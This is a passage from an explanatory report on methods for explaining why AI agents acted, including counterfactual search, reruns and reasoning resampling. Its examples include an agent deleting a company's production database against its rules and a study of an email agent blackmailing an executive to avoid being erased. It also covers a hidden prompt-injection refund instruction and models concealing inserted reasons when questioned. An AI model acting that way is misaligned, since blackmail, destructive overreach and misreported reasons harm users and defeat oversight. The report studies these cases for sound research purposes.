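The methods then available for agents covered only one of the 15 kinds, which changes features of the state to change one action. Olson and colleagues generated altered screens for agents playing Atari games. Huber and colleagues developed GANterfactual-RL, which trains a neural network to translate a state in which the agent takes one action into a similar state in which it takes another.

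The taxonomy is a useful list of questions, but it doesn't provide a way to answer most of them. Some are easier to answer for language-model agents, because goals and rules often appear as text in the prompt. The policy note, for example, is an expectation that an analyst can edit like any other input. But if the model learned a preference for high ratings in training, that preference is in its weights, and there may be no sentence to edit.

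### Alternatives the agent could have reached

In *RACCER* (2023), Gajcin and Dusparic searched for a sequence of actions A that leads from the current state x to a state x′ where the agent would choose the desired action a′. Their method scores each sequence on three properties, and lower is better for all of them:

- Reachability is the number of actions in A.
- Fidelity is 1 minus the probability that the agent would choose those actions. The method estimates this probability from the agent's own values for each action.
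- Stochastic certainty is 1 minus the probability that the agent chooses a′ after A, given that chance may change the environment on the way.

Fidelity rules out alternatives that the agent would hardly ever have brought about. Suppose an agent needs a key to open a door and picks the blue one 95% of the time. The agent might also have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key, but that path has a fidelity score of at least 0.95. The measure also penalises long paths a second time. Five steps with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of 0.33, so they score 0.67 even though every step was likely.

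RACCER finds sequences by growing a tree from x. In each round, it picks a promising or little-explored state and tries every available action from there. It scores the new states by a weighted sum of the three properties, repeating each sequence 10 times to estimate certainty, and passes the scores back up the tree. After 300 rounds, it returns the best-scoring state in which the agent would choose a′.

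One test used a five-by-five grid where the agent has to shoot a dragon, and trees and walls that block its shot can grow back. RACCER's counterfactuals always led to the desired action and always obeyed the rules of the game. Of GANterfactual-RL's counterfactuals, 58% led to the desired action and 76% obeyed the rules. RACCER also did better on its own three properties, as expected, since it optimises them. But it found a counterfactual for only 75.4% of the queries. In 80 of the 123 failures, a well-trained agent would never take the desired action.

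Gajcin and Dusparic then recruited 153 people and analysed answers from the 121 who passed attention checks. Participants saw 10 of an agent's decisions with counterfactuals from one of the two methods, then predicted what the agent would do in 10 other states. Those who had seen RACCER's explanations were right 76.19% of the time, compared with 70.94% for the other group (p = 0.0185). RACCER did not help people tell which of two agents cared more about cost and which about speed (53.17% against 58.62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance). There was no group without explanations, so we can't tell from this study whether either method was better than none. The prediction task tests how well people understand the agent's usual behaviour rather than one past action.

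RACCER searches for what would have to happen from now on for the agent to do a′, but after an incident, people want to know what should have been different beforehand. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) addresses this with RACCER-Rewind, a variant that goes back several steps and searches for other past actions that would have led to a different decision. Another variant, RACCER-Advance, still looks forward. Both replace RACCER's tree with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate sequences and repeatedly recombines the best.

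One study compared four methods of finding counterfactuals on a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme, with five stations and 38 features describing the state. The agent decides how many bikes to move and between which stations. The researchers picked the 100 of 306 states where the choice of action mattered most, and each method found a counterfactual for 99% of them.

| Method | Time per explanation | Features changed | Plausible states |
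|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | under 1 millisecond, after about 14 hours of training | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER, tree search | 191 seconds | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 seconds | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 seconds | 59% | 100% |

These changes are hardly minimal, since RACCER-Rewind altered about 23 of the 38 features on average and even the tree search altered about 12. The target was also easy to reach, because any different action counted, even moving seven bikes instead of six. There was no user study. All three RACCER methods have to return the environment to an earlier state and try other actions from there, and the team had to modify the simulator to do this. A company can seldom return a live system and everyone using it to an earlier state. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes that RACCER needs access to the environment's dynamics.

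### Why this action and not that one?

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes the psychologist Denis Hilton's view that every why-question has "an implicit *rather than* built into it". Researchers call the action that happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". At PocketOS, the foil could be asking Crane or deleting some other volume, and each may call for a different answer.

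People who ask why something happened often don't state the foil, the alternative they have in mind. In *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026), participants inferred it mainly from what they thought the questioner had expected to happen. Language models differed in how they chose foils, and their choices did not consistently match their own judgments of what was expected. Anyone who asks a language model to explain an agent's action should therefore name the alternative.

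For some agents, a program can work out the answer from the rules that produced the action. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, does this for agents built on beliefs, desires and intentions. Such an agent follows a tree of goals and plans, with conditions that determine which plans are available. In one example, it can get coffee from the kitchen with a staff card, from a colleague's office if she is in, or from a shop if it has money. It fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

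- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- The colleague was out.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.
- It preferred using its own card to borrowing one.

If the question is why the agent got its own card instead of a colleague's, only two parts of the explanation are left: the agent had its own card, and it preferred to use it. The method drops goals that the actual action and the alternative (the foil) share, along with the conditions for earlier steps. If the questioner gives no foil, the method combines the answers for all the possible foils. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees and found that contrastive explanations stayed roughly the same length once full explanations exceeded about 10 parts.

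Winikoff then tested the explanations on people. Participants read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone, and received full, contrastive or no explanations. The analysis covered 104 of the 161 responses, excluding those that failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. When shown both kinds of explanation, people preferred contrastive ones in two scenarios and full ones in two others, with no clear preference in the other two. Those who received contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than those who received full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust ratings were 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone.

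Neither kind of explanation clearly increased trust compared with giving none. In two scenarios, people who got full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who got none. A badly chosen foil may account for some of the mixed results. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation compared two ways of flipping a pancake, using a spatula and tossing it, so it didn't mention that the pancake was ready to flip. Participants who wondered why the robot was flipping it at all got no answer.

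The content of Winikoff's explanations is faithful by design because it comes from the same tree that selected the action. A language-model agent has no such tree, and asking the model to write one afterwards would produce another account that needs checking.

### Simulating the alternatives

Another approach is to simulate what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to actions that are quantities, such as doses of insulin. Starting from the same state as a recorded run, they look for a sequence of actions that earns more reward and stays as close as possible to the original. The distance between the two sequences is

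D = Σ |aₜ − a′ₜ| / (|aₜ| + δ)

where aₜ is the recorded action at step t, a′ₜ is the new one, and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The method trains a new policy to maximise total reward minus λ × D. It can also fix what the policy does in some states, so that it follows a doctor's instructions there. In one simulated hour of a diabetes patient's treatment, it raised the reward from 12.8 to 13.7 with a distance of 1.13, while giving the prescribed dose whenever blood glucose fell below 100 mg/dL.

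In a simulated moon landing, the method found a better sequence of actions for 81% of recorded runs. Rerunning the original policy did so for 61%, so finding a better sequence is weak evidence that the recorded actions were at fault. The test set had only 12 runs. The method changes the agent's actions but not the situation, so it can show, for example, that a smaller dose would have worked better, but not what would have led the agent to give one.

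Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, use language models to turn questions in ordinary language into simulations. A user can ask about a different action, a more cautious style or an entirely different controller. For a more cautious style, the system moves each new action only part of the way towards the recorded one:

new action = previous new action + α × (recorded action − previous new action)

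with α between 0 and 1. With GPT-4.1, the system chose the right kind of analysis for 96.6% of 90 test questions without examples and 97.5% with them. These figures measure whether it understood the question, not whether the explanation was right. In one test, an agent controlled the water levels in four connected tanks, and one level briefly moved the wrong way. Simulating the opposite actions fixed this but made the same problem worse in another tank. That is a good reason to prefer the agent's actions, though the agent need not have chosen them for that reason.

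In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) let a language model choose which alternatives to simulate. Their system, AXIS, gives the model a record of the traffic and a question, such as why a car changed lanes. The model can remove a vehicle, add one, make one act differently, or look up what a vehicle was doing at a given moment. After each result, it drafts an explanation and makes another query, for up to 10 rounds, then writes a final answer.

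In one scenario, a car moved left because another had cut in front and was slowing to turn. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 said that the other car had moved ahead and created space. With AXIS, it correctly said that the car had moved left to avoid being held up.

The team tested AXIS with five language models on 10 driving scenarios. A sixth, Claude 3.5, rated each explanation's correctness by comparing it with one written by the researchers. It also used the explanations to predict the car's goal and next action. Each cell shows the result without the simulator, then with AXIS:

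| Model | Correctness (1 to 5) | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00, 3.23 | 59%, 73% | 59%, 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64, 3.18 | 50%, 73% | 59%, 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14, 3.59 | 45%, 64% | 27%, 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59, 4.23 | 55%, 68% | 59%, 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73, 4.00 | 50%, 50% | 59%, 50% |

Correctness improved for every model, but the comparison favours AXIS because the team scored the explanations from every round and reported the best one, which gave AXIS several attempts. The percentages are consistent with 22 questions per model, so a rise from 59% to 73% would be three more correct answers. Without an explanation, Claude correctly predicted 56% of goals and 53% of next actions.

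AXIS did worst when a vehicle behaved irrationally or was hidden from view. The language models seemed to assume that everyone drove sensibly and never proposed a simulation in which someone did not. This is a serious weakness when investigating incidents, because they often involve something unusual.

Errors in the simulator also carry over into all these explanations. If the simulated car brakes sooner than the real one would have, removing another vehicle may appear to change nothing. An investigator can at least check whether the simulator reproduces the recorded run before relying on its alternatives. However, a simulator that reproduces the run can still be wrong about situations that never occurred.

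### An easy change need not be the cause

Adding a line to the refund agent's instructions forbidding all refunds is a small change that would probably have prevented the refund in question. It would also have prevented refunds that customers had asked for and deserved, so it doesn't explain why the agent issued this one. A search that looks only for small changes cannot distinguish this blanket ban from the memory entry.

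Gyevnár and colleagues draw on a psychological theory that offers a way to rank causes. In this theory, people tend to pick a cause that correlates with the effect across similar situations. If a drunk driver hits a tree, people blame the drinking more than the tree, because on similar roads the same driver would probably have crashed even without that tree, while a sober driver would not have.

By this measure, the memory has a larger effect than the user's message across all eight rows of the refund table. The average probability of a refund is 0.40 with the memory and 0.03 without it, compared with 0.32 with the user's message and 0.11 without it. But the ranking depends on which situations the analyst treats as similar, and some of those eight may never occur. Deciding whether something was the actual cause of a particular harm requires a stricter test.

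It is hard to construct a clean alternative situation for a language-model agent. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) studied web agents that try to use page elements that do not exist. To provoke this error, the researchers edited an agent's list of available actions to remove the valid option it had chosen. The agent made the error in only 38% of cases, and the run diverged from the original within one step. In other tests, altering the list did not change the agent's choice because the chosen element also appeared earlier in its history.

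Older methods rely on a known set of states and on runs that an analyst can compare step by step, and the open web offers neither. For an agent like the one at PocketOS, it is more practical to choose a few plausible changes by hand, such as removing the credential error or the token, and test each one over many runs.

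## What does rerunning the agent show?

What a rerun shows depends on what the analyst changes and on whether the agent gets new random draws. Suppose a company reruns the refund agent without its memory entry, and this time the agent looks up the parcel instead of issuing a refund. The memory may have led to the original refund, but the difference could also be chance, because the agent issues no refund 60% of the time even with the memory.

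| Procedure | Context | Random draws | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | Unchanged | Same as in the recorded run | Does the record reproduce the run? |
| Resampling | Unchanged, or with one change | New each time | How often would the agent do this? |
| Counterfactual | With one change | Same as in the recorded run | What would the agent have done this time? |

Some software uses these words differently. In the documentation for an agent-testing tool from Dreadnode, "turn resample" sends one request to the model many times without running any tools, while "replay" restarts the agent from a chosen point and lets it continue, running tools as needed. Both count as resampling under the table's definitions, because the agent chooses again.

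An exact replay shows that the record is complete enough to reproduce the run, but it can't explain an action by itself because nothing in it changes. Exact replay is also hard to achieve. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) cites a test in which Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times with its randomness turned off. They got 80 different replies, which matched for the first 102 tokens and then diverged. The replies differed because servers process requests in batches, and the batch size slightly affects rounding in the model's calculations. With software that removes this effect, all 1,000 replies were identical. A new graphics chip or software version can still break a replay. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) found that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed replays exactly.

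### The same luck in a different context

A counterfactual requires a rule for applying the randomness from the agent's actual run to a context that never occurred. A structural causal model provides such a rule and describes a system as a set of equations, each of which computes one variable from its causes and a random noise term.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) applies this to how a language model writes. The network computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampler then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Changing the text changes the probabilities, but the probabilities alone don't determine which token the sampler would have picked with the same randomness. Reusing the random seed isn't enough either, because if the changed text is longer or shorter, the random numbers no longer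 line up with the same tokens.

Their solution is a sampling rule called Gumbel-Max. For each possible token t, the sampler draws a random number g(t) from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped with a longer tail on the right. It then picks the token with the highest value of

log p(t) + g(t)

This rule picks each token with exactly the probability p(t), so the model's behaviour doesn't change. But the randomness now comes from a set of numbers, the noise, which an analyst can keep fixed while the probabilities change. To work out a counterfactual, the analyst infers the noise from what happened, makes the change, and predicts again with the same noise.

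The refund agent is simple enough to do this by hand if its decision is a single draw between a refund (R) and no refund (N). Under Gumbel-Max, the agent issues a refund when

g(R) − g(N) > log((1 − p)/p)

where p is the probability of a refund. In the actual run p was 0.40, so the threshold was 0.41. The agent did issue a refund, so the difference between the two random numbers must have been above 0.41. Removing the memory lowers p to 0.03 and raises the threshold to 3.48. Only 3% of all possible draws are that high. However, the actual draw was among the highest 40%, so the probability that it was also above 3.48 is 0.03/0.40, or 7.5%.

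A fresh rerun without the memory would issue a refund only 3% of the time. The counterfactual figure is higher because the original refund is evidence that the draw favoured refunds.

If the operator kept the random numbers, they don't have to be inferred, and the answer is a plain yes or no. Chatzi and colleagues keep them by storing the state of the random number generator at every token. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) instead infers the likely noise from the finished text.

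### What reruns cannot settle

The 7.5% figure depends on the choice of Gumbel-Max. Rerunning the agent many times can show that it issues a refund 40% of the time with the memory and 3% without it, but not how often the same random draw would lead to a refund in both cases.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely states of luck, and the agent gives a refund in 40 of them with the memory and in 3 without it. If those 3 are all among the 40, the probability that the agent would still have given the refund without the memory is 3/40, or 7.5%. If none are, it is zero. Any overlap in between also fits the data. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026), for example, keeps the observed choice if the agent's situation is unchanged and draws a new one if it changes, which gives 3% here.

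More reruns don't narrow this range, because each one shows what a draw does in one context and never what the same draw would have done in the other. Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable. The width of the range depends on the probabilities involved:

| Part removed | Refunds in fresh reruns | Gumbel-Max | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 3% | 7.5% | 0 to 7.5% |
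| User's message | 10% | 25% | 0 to 25% |
| Policy note | 80% | 100% | 50% to 100% |

The choice of noise model affects the conclusion about the policy note much more than the one about the memory. Under any noise model, the probability that the refund would not have happened without the memory is at least 92.5%. Without the policy note, this refund would certainly still have happened under Gumbel-Max, but under another noise model the probability is about 50%.

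Real samplers can differ in this way. A common kind draws one number between 0 and 1 and gives each action a share of that range. If refunds always come first, the agent issues a refund for draws below 0.40 with the note and below 0.80 without it, so every draw that produced a refund with the note would also produce one without it. If the sampler instead lists the most probable action first, the agent issues a refund for draws above 0.60 with the note and below 0.80 without it, so only half of the refunds issued with the note would still happen without it. Nobody could tell these two samplers apart in normal use, and the order in which they list actions has nothing to do with anyone's reasons for a refund. An operator who knows the sampler and kept the draw can get a definite answer, but it may reflect that order more than the decision.

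The choice of method matters even more for language models, which have large vocabularies. Mahale simulated pairs of token distributions in which 18% of the probability had moved from some tokens to others. A method designed to make the two sampled tokens match as often as possible did so 82% of the time. When a single random number was reused with a fixed token order, the tokens matched up to 63% of the time with a vocabulary of 32 tokens, but as little as 0.4% of the time with 100,000. Mahale used artificial distributions and did not test a language model.

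### Counterfactual text, actions and instructions

Gumbel-Max tends to preserve the original outcome. Suppose a model picks token A when A has a probability of 0.6 and token B has 0.4. If a change to the context raises A's probability to 0.7, Gumbel-Max guarantees that the model picks A again, while a fresh rerun would pick B 30% of the time. Chatzi and colleagues call this property counterfactual stability and acknowledge that whether it is appropriate depends on the application.

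In one example, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island and loses everything. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model rewrite the rest. With new random draws for picking each token, the story diverged after a few words. With the original draws, it stayed the same for longer, but then gave Maeve a happy reunion with her lost love. Across 4,000 single-token changes to answers from two small models, reusing the original draws produced text closer to the original than new draws did.

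Keeping the draws can also reveal effects that don't show up in averages. The same model invented census records for 114 people, and the median income was identical for women and men. Changing a man to a woman while keeping the draws usually left the person's income the same or lowered it, and changing a woman to a man usually left it the same or raised it.

However, preserving tokens can change the meaning of an action. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a text adventure in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In a different scene, the agent meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. A token-level method makes option 2 more likely in the lion scene because the agent picked it before, even though that earlier choice showed caution. The refund agent would have the same problem if its software numbered the tools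 and removing one shifted the numbers.

Pona and colleagues therefore apply the three steps to a label for the action's meaning, such as "cautious" or "bold". They infer the noise behind the observed label, predict the label in the new context, and then randomly choose an action that fits the predicted label, in proportion to how often the agent would pick each such action in that context. This requires only samples from the model, so it works on commercial models whose probabilities are hidden.

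One test altered the internal state of GPT-2 XL, an older language model, so that it wrote biographies of women instead of men. The most probable profession changed in 4% of cases with the paper's method and 40% with the token-level method. Another test replaced the last token of a prompt, and the emotion of the model's text changed in 2% and 32% of cases, respectively. Both tests count an unchanged profession or emotion as success, which is the result the method is built to produce. If the model associates certain jobs with men, changing the gender might really have changed the job, and a method that holds the job fixed would hide that effect. The analyst's choice of labels therefore partly determines the result in advance.

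Changing an agent's instruction affects its surroundings as well as what it writes. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) study an agent that configures a mobile phone network and reports the results to its operator. To find out what the agent would have reported if the operator had asked for something else, they reuse the agent's random draws and use the recorded run to infer random conditions in the network, such as the traffic at the time. They then simulate how the network would respond to the new configuration.

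The "real" network in the experiment was a detailed simulator, so rerunning it with the same random seed gave the right answer. In each of 100 cases, GPT-4 compared three reports with that answer and chose one. It chose the report from the paper's method 92 times, the one from a fresh rerun of the detailed network 8 times, and never the one from a fresh run of the simpler simulator that the method uses. This is good evidence that information from the recorded run helps, although the method can't be expected to do as well on a network whose randomness nobody can reproduce. The system can also return several possible reports, enough to include an adequate one at a chosen rate. In tests, the miss rate stayed close to the target.

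### Resampling an agent's reasoning

Most investigators can't keep the draws, so they resample. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) does this for the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. In the test scenario, an email agent called Alex learns that a company's technology chief, Kyle, will erase it at 5pm. Other emails reveal that Kyle is having an affair. For each of four open models, the study used 20 runs in which the agent resorted to blackmail.

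To measure the effect of one sentence, they cut the reasoning just before it and let the model continue 100 times. Another model sorted each outcome into one of six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. They kept the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning and compared the outcomes with those that followed the original sentence:

importance of S = KL(outcomes without S ‖ outcomes with S)

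The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of outcomes have the same distribution and grows as their distributions differ. For the refund agent, removing the memory would give a score of 0.39, using natural logarithms. The score is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a sentence encouraged or discouraged the action.

A removed thought often comes back, because whatever prompted it is still in the context. If an analyst deletes the refund agent's remark that past refunds earned high ratings, the agent can read the memory entry and make the same remark two sentences later. The importance score then measures only the effect of delaying the remark, and may be close to zero even if the thought was essential. Macar and colleagues therefore find the closest match to the thought in the new text, cut there, resample, and repeat until the thought is gone. The number of rounds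 this takes is the thought's resilience. They then recalculate importance using only continuations in which the thought never returns.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their importance scores were only 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, a score of 0.002 is a shift of about three percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan scored higher. Before the correction for returning thoughts, all kinds of sentences looked about equally important.

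Plans score high partly because an agent that never writes a plan to threaten Kyle is unlikely to end up threatening him. The low scores for self-preservation are more informative. Macar and colleagues suggest that sentences about self-preservation are rationalisations after the fact, but they do not rule out a role for self-preservation, because their method examines only the text.

Another reason for caution is that every continuation had the same prompt, which told the agent to consider what its situation implied for its ability to continue pursuing its goals. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Hopman and colleagues removed this instruction from a similar test, and blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%. Such an instruction could influence every sentence of the reasoning, so that any single remark about survival has little additional effect.

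Researchers had often tested a model's reasoning by inserting sentences they wrote themselves. Macar and colleagues compared these handwritten sentences with resampled ones, which the model itself generated at the same point. They tried to discourage blackmail with sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts. Handwritten sentences had little effect on the final action, as did sentences from other models or other runs. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. In the text right after the insertion, the model ignored 24.5% of the handwritten sentences and 11.4% of the resampled ones. Resampled sentences may work better not only because they sound natural, but also because they may contain more detail about the situation than a stock phrase such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this".

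The same team also used resampling to study a model's general tendencies. They had Qwen3-8B assess job applicants and generated 500 chains of thought for each version of a résumé, but continued only once from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and found that remarks about an applicant being overqualified tended to lead to rejection.

### Resampling steps and changing the context

Shah applies resampling to whole steps of an agent's run. In the main example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. Shah's software restarts the agent at each step and counts how often the refund still happens.

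Restarting at an early step also gives every later step new draws. If the refund agent begins with a greeting that influences nothing, restarting at the greeting still prevents the refund 60% of the time. Shah therefore looks for the point of commitment, the last step at which a restart still clearly changes the outcome. Mahale instead redraws one step and keeps the original draws for all later steps.

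Mahale compared the two approaches on an artificial run of four steps. One step retrieves information, a later one acts on it and usually follows it, and the other two do nothing. With new draws throughout, the retrieval and a useless step before it had exactly the same effect. With the later draws kept, the useless steps correctly scored zero. But a score of zero doesn't prove that a step was irrelevant, because the retrieval also scored zero in about one run in ten. In those runs, the acting step did the opposite of what the retrieval indicated, and the retrieval's direct and indirect effects on the outcome cancelled out.

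In 60 simulated runs, Shah's rule always picked the acting step, but with the later draws kept, the retrieval had the largest effect in 52 runs. Mahale considers both answers defensible, because one shows when the outcome was settled and the other shows which step made the difference. Resampling also can't assess a step that the agent takes every time, since each redraw gives the same action. Other methods force a change instead. According to *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), CausalFlow replaces a step with a workable alternative and checks whether a failed run then succeeds.

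Analysts can also edit what the agent reads. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated such experiments on unexpected behaviour, mostly in ordinary chats but also in some agent runs. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a function could return in 26 of 30 answers. After the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in 1 of 30. This edit is unusually clean because the names don't affect what the code does.

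Agents' choices often have several causes. In a case study from Aditya and Gerson's *Why did my model do that?*, Kimi K2.5 had to improve a funding email for a company whose files showed that its main client used its product to monitor an ethnic minority. The model disclosed this to the investors in 65% of runs. Removing the ethical content from the files lowered the rate to 35%, and only removing several kinds of content together lowered it to about 3%.

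The ethical content mattered on average, but these figures only loosely constrain what would have happened in a single run. If the model warned the investors in one run, the probability that it would still have warned them without the ethical content could be anywhere from 0 to 54%.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose an analyst wants to tell two action rates, p₁ and p₂, apart. A standard design accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of runs needed in each condition is roughly

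n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Rates to tell apart | Runs in each condition |
|---|---|
| 40% and 3% | 16 |
| 40% and 10% | 29 |
| 40% and 30% | 354 |
| 40% and 35% | 1,468 |

The formula is unreliable for very small numbers, so 30 runs would be safer than 16. Detecting a large effect takes few runs, but ruling out a small one takes thousands. Karvonen and colleagues used 30 answers per prompt. They counted an edit as effective if it changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as ineffective if it changed the rate by at most 15, and they did not use the cases in between. This is sensible with 30 answers, but an edit they counted as ineffective may still have had a modest effect.

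By the same formula, 100 continuations per sentence can reliably detect only shifts of about 20 percentage points or more from a rate of 50%. The finding about self-preservation in *Thought Branches* therefore depends on averaging over many sentences and runs. A single self-preservation sentence could still have had a large effect in one run.

Sampling error also adds to the uncertainty about a counterfactual. If the refund agent issues 3 refunds in 100 runs without its memory, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 1% to 8.5%. If the true rate were 8.5%, the upper limit on the counterfactual probability would be 21% instead of 7.5%. More runs would reduce the sampling error, but not the uncertainty that comes from the unknown noise.

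Rare actions take especially many runs to study. If an agent deletes a database in one of every 1,000 runs from the same starting point, an analyst needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Testing many edits also risks false alarms. At the 5% significance level, 20 edits with no effect will produce one false alarm on average.

### Contexts that no real run would contain

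An edit can create a situation the agent would never encounter. For example, an analyst might delete the refund agent's memory entry but keep its later remark about high ratings. Restarting the agent from the point of the deletion avoids this. Mahale's method for isolating a step's direct effect has a similar problem because it changes one step and holds the later ones fixed. In the four-step example, the agent would have taken the fixed later action only about one time in ten after the retrieval changed.

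*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment that combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, in 396 pairs where the two decisions had led to different actions. With about 90% of the transplanted reasoning in place, the model's preferred action matched the reasoning in 68.9% of pairs. When the prompt and the reasoning had led to the same action, the figure was 98.5%. Reasoning text can therefore outweigh the prompt when the two conflict. In a real run, however, the model writes its reasoning in response to the prompt, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed to any actual decision.

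Macar and colleagues used a milder mismatch between prompt and reasoning to study how a hint affects a model that never mentions it. They told a model that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, then copied progressively longer portions of its reasoning into the same question without the hint. As the copied portion grew, the wrong answer usually became gradually more common, which suggests that the hint had biased many small steps. The artificial context is useful here because it separates the hint from the reasoning it influenced.

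Even a natural-looking edit may change more than the analyst intends. Aditya and Gerson found that editing the prompt and environment was their most effective way to test explanations, but they warn that it can be hard to know what an edit changes. For instance, removing the ethical content from a legal review could also make the legal risks look smaller.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests that a language model could simulate the results of tool calls to live services that no longer respond in the same way. To test whether the PocketOS agent would have asked for help if it had found no token, an analyst would need a copy of the files as they were before its search, with the token removed. The analyst would also have to redirect any requests the agent made to Railway to a simulation.

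## Can the agent's own account of the action be trusted?

Asking an agent why it acted costs far less than rebuilding its environment for a rerun. The value of the reply depends on when a model wrote it and what information that model had. People use "the agent's explanation" for three kinds of text:

| Account | When a model writes it | What the model has to go on | Could it have influenced the action? |
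|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Before the action | The history of the run | Yes |
| Answer to a later question | After the action, often once the harm is known | The transcript, sometimes without the earlier reasoning, and the question | No |
| Another model's account | During or after the run | Whatever a developer passes to it | Not if it comes after the action |

A language model usually has no separate memory of having acted. When somebody questions it later, the software passes the conversation back through the model, which writes a continuation. Its weights are the same, so it may guess better than an outside reader about its own behaviour, but it is still interpreting a transcript. That transcript may be incomplete. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) points out that the standard chat formats of two open models, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, remove earlier reasoning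 from the prompt. In that case, an investigator with the full log has more evidence than the agent.

### The PocketOS confession

Crane questioned the agent after the database had gone. According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the agent replied that nobody had asked it to delete anything, that it had acted to "fix" the credential mismatch, and that it had not read Railway's documentation on volumes. Tom's Guide's *I guessed instead of verifying* also quoted its claim to have guessed that the deletion "would be scoped to staging only". These statements need different evidence:

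| Statement in the confession | Where the agent could have found it |
|---|---|
| Nobody asked for a deletion | The user's messages |
| The action broke the agent's rules | Its instructions |
| It did not read the documentation | The list of steps it had taken |
| It guessed that only staging would be affected | Its earlier reasoning, if that mentioned the guess; otherwise an inference from the outcome |
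| It meant to fix the credential mismatch | Its earlier reasoning, or an inference from the order of events |

Anyone with the transcript could check the first three statements, and a different model could have written them. The other two are about why the agent acted. If the agent described the volume as part of staging in its reasoning just before the command, that would be good evidence that it mixed up the two environments. If not, it may have inferred this explanation from the result, since a mix-up is an obvious explanation for deleting production data during work on staging.

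The wording of the confession is another reason for caution. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reported that the reply included a rule, in capitals and with an expletive, never to guess, which Gizmodo took to be an instruction the agent had received. The agent then wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying. A model that has just quoted a rule against guessing is likely to describe its conduct as guessing, whether or not that is the best description. The user had also just lost his company's data, and Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* noted that AI agents sometimes write what will appease the user.

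The confession is still useful as a list of things to test. An analyst could add a line to the agent's context saying that the volume also held production data, then resample from just before the deletion. If the deletions stopped, that would show that the missing information mattered, but not that the agent had made the guess it later described.

### Asking about an action with a known cause

Researchers can test such answers when they know what caused the action. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein appeared in more than 99% of the answers. They then inserted a reason to leave Einstein out into the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it. Some reasons were extreme, such as hatred of humans, and others were plausible, such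 as propagandists having misused his name. They then asked the model why Einstein was missing. They did this for 50 lists, with 100 runs for each model and kind of reason.

| Model | Item left out: extreme, plausible | Reason disclosed: extreme, plausible |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74%, 56% | 5%, 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 92%, 93% | 18%, 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92%, 86% | 1%, 14% |

The inserted reasons strongly affected the lists, but the models rarely mentioned them when asked. Instead, they gave more respectable reasons, such as wanting scientists from a range of fields.

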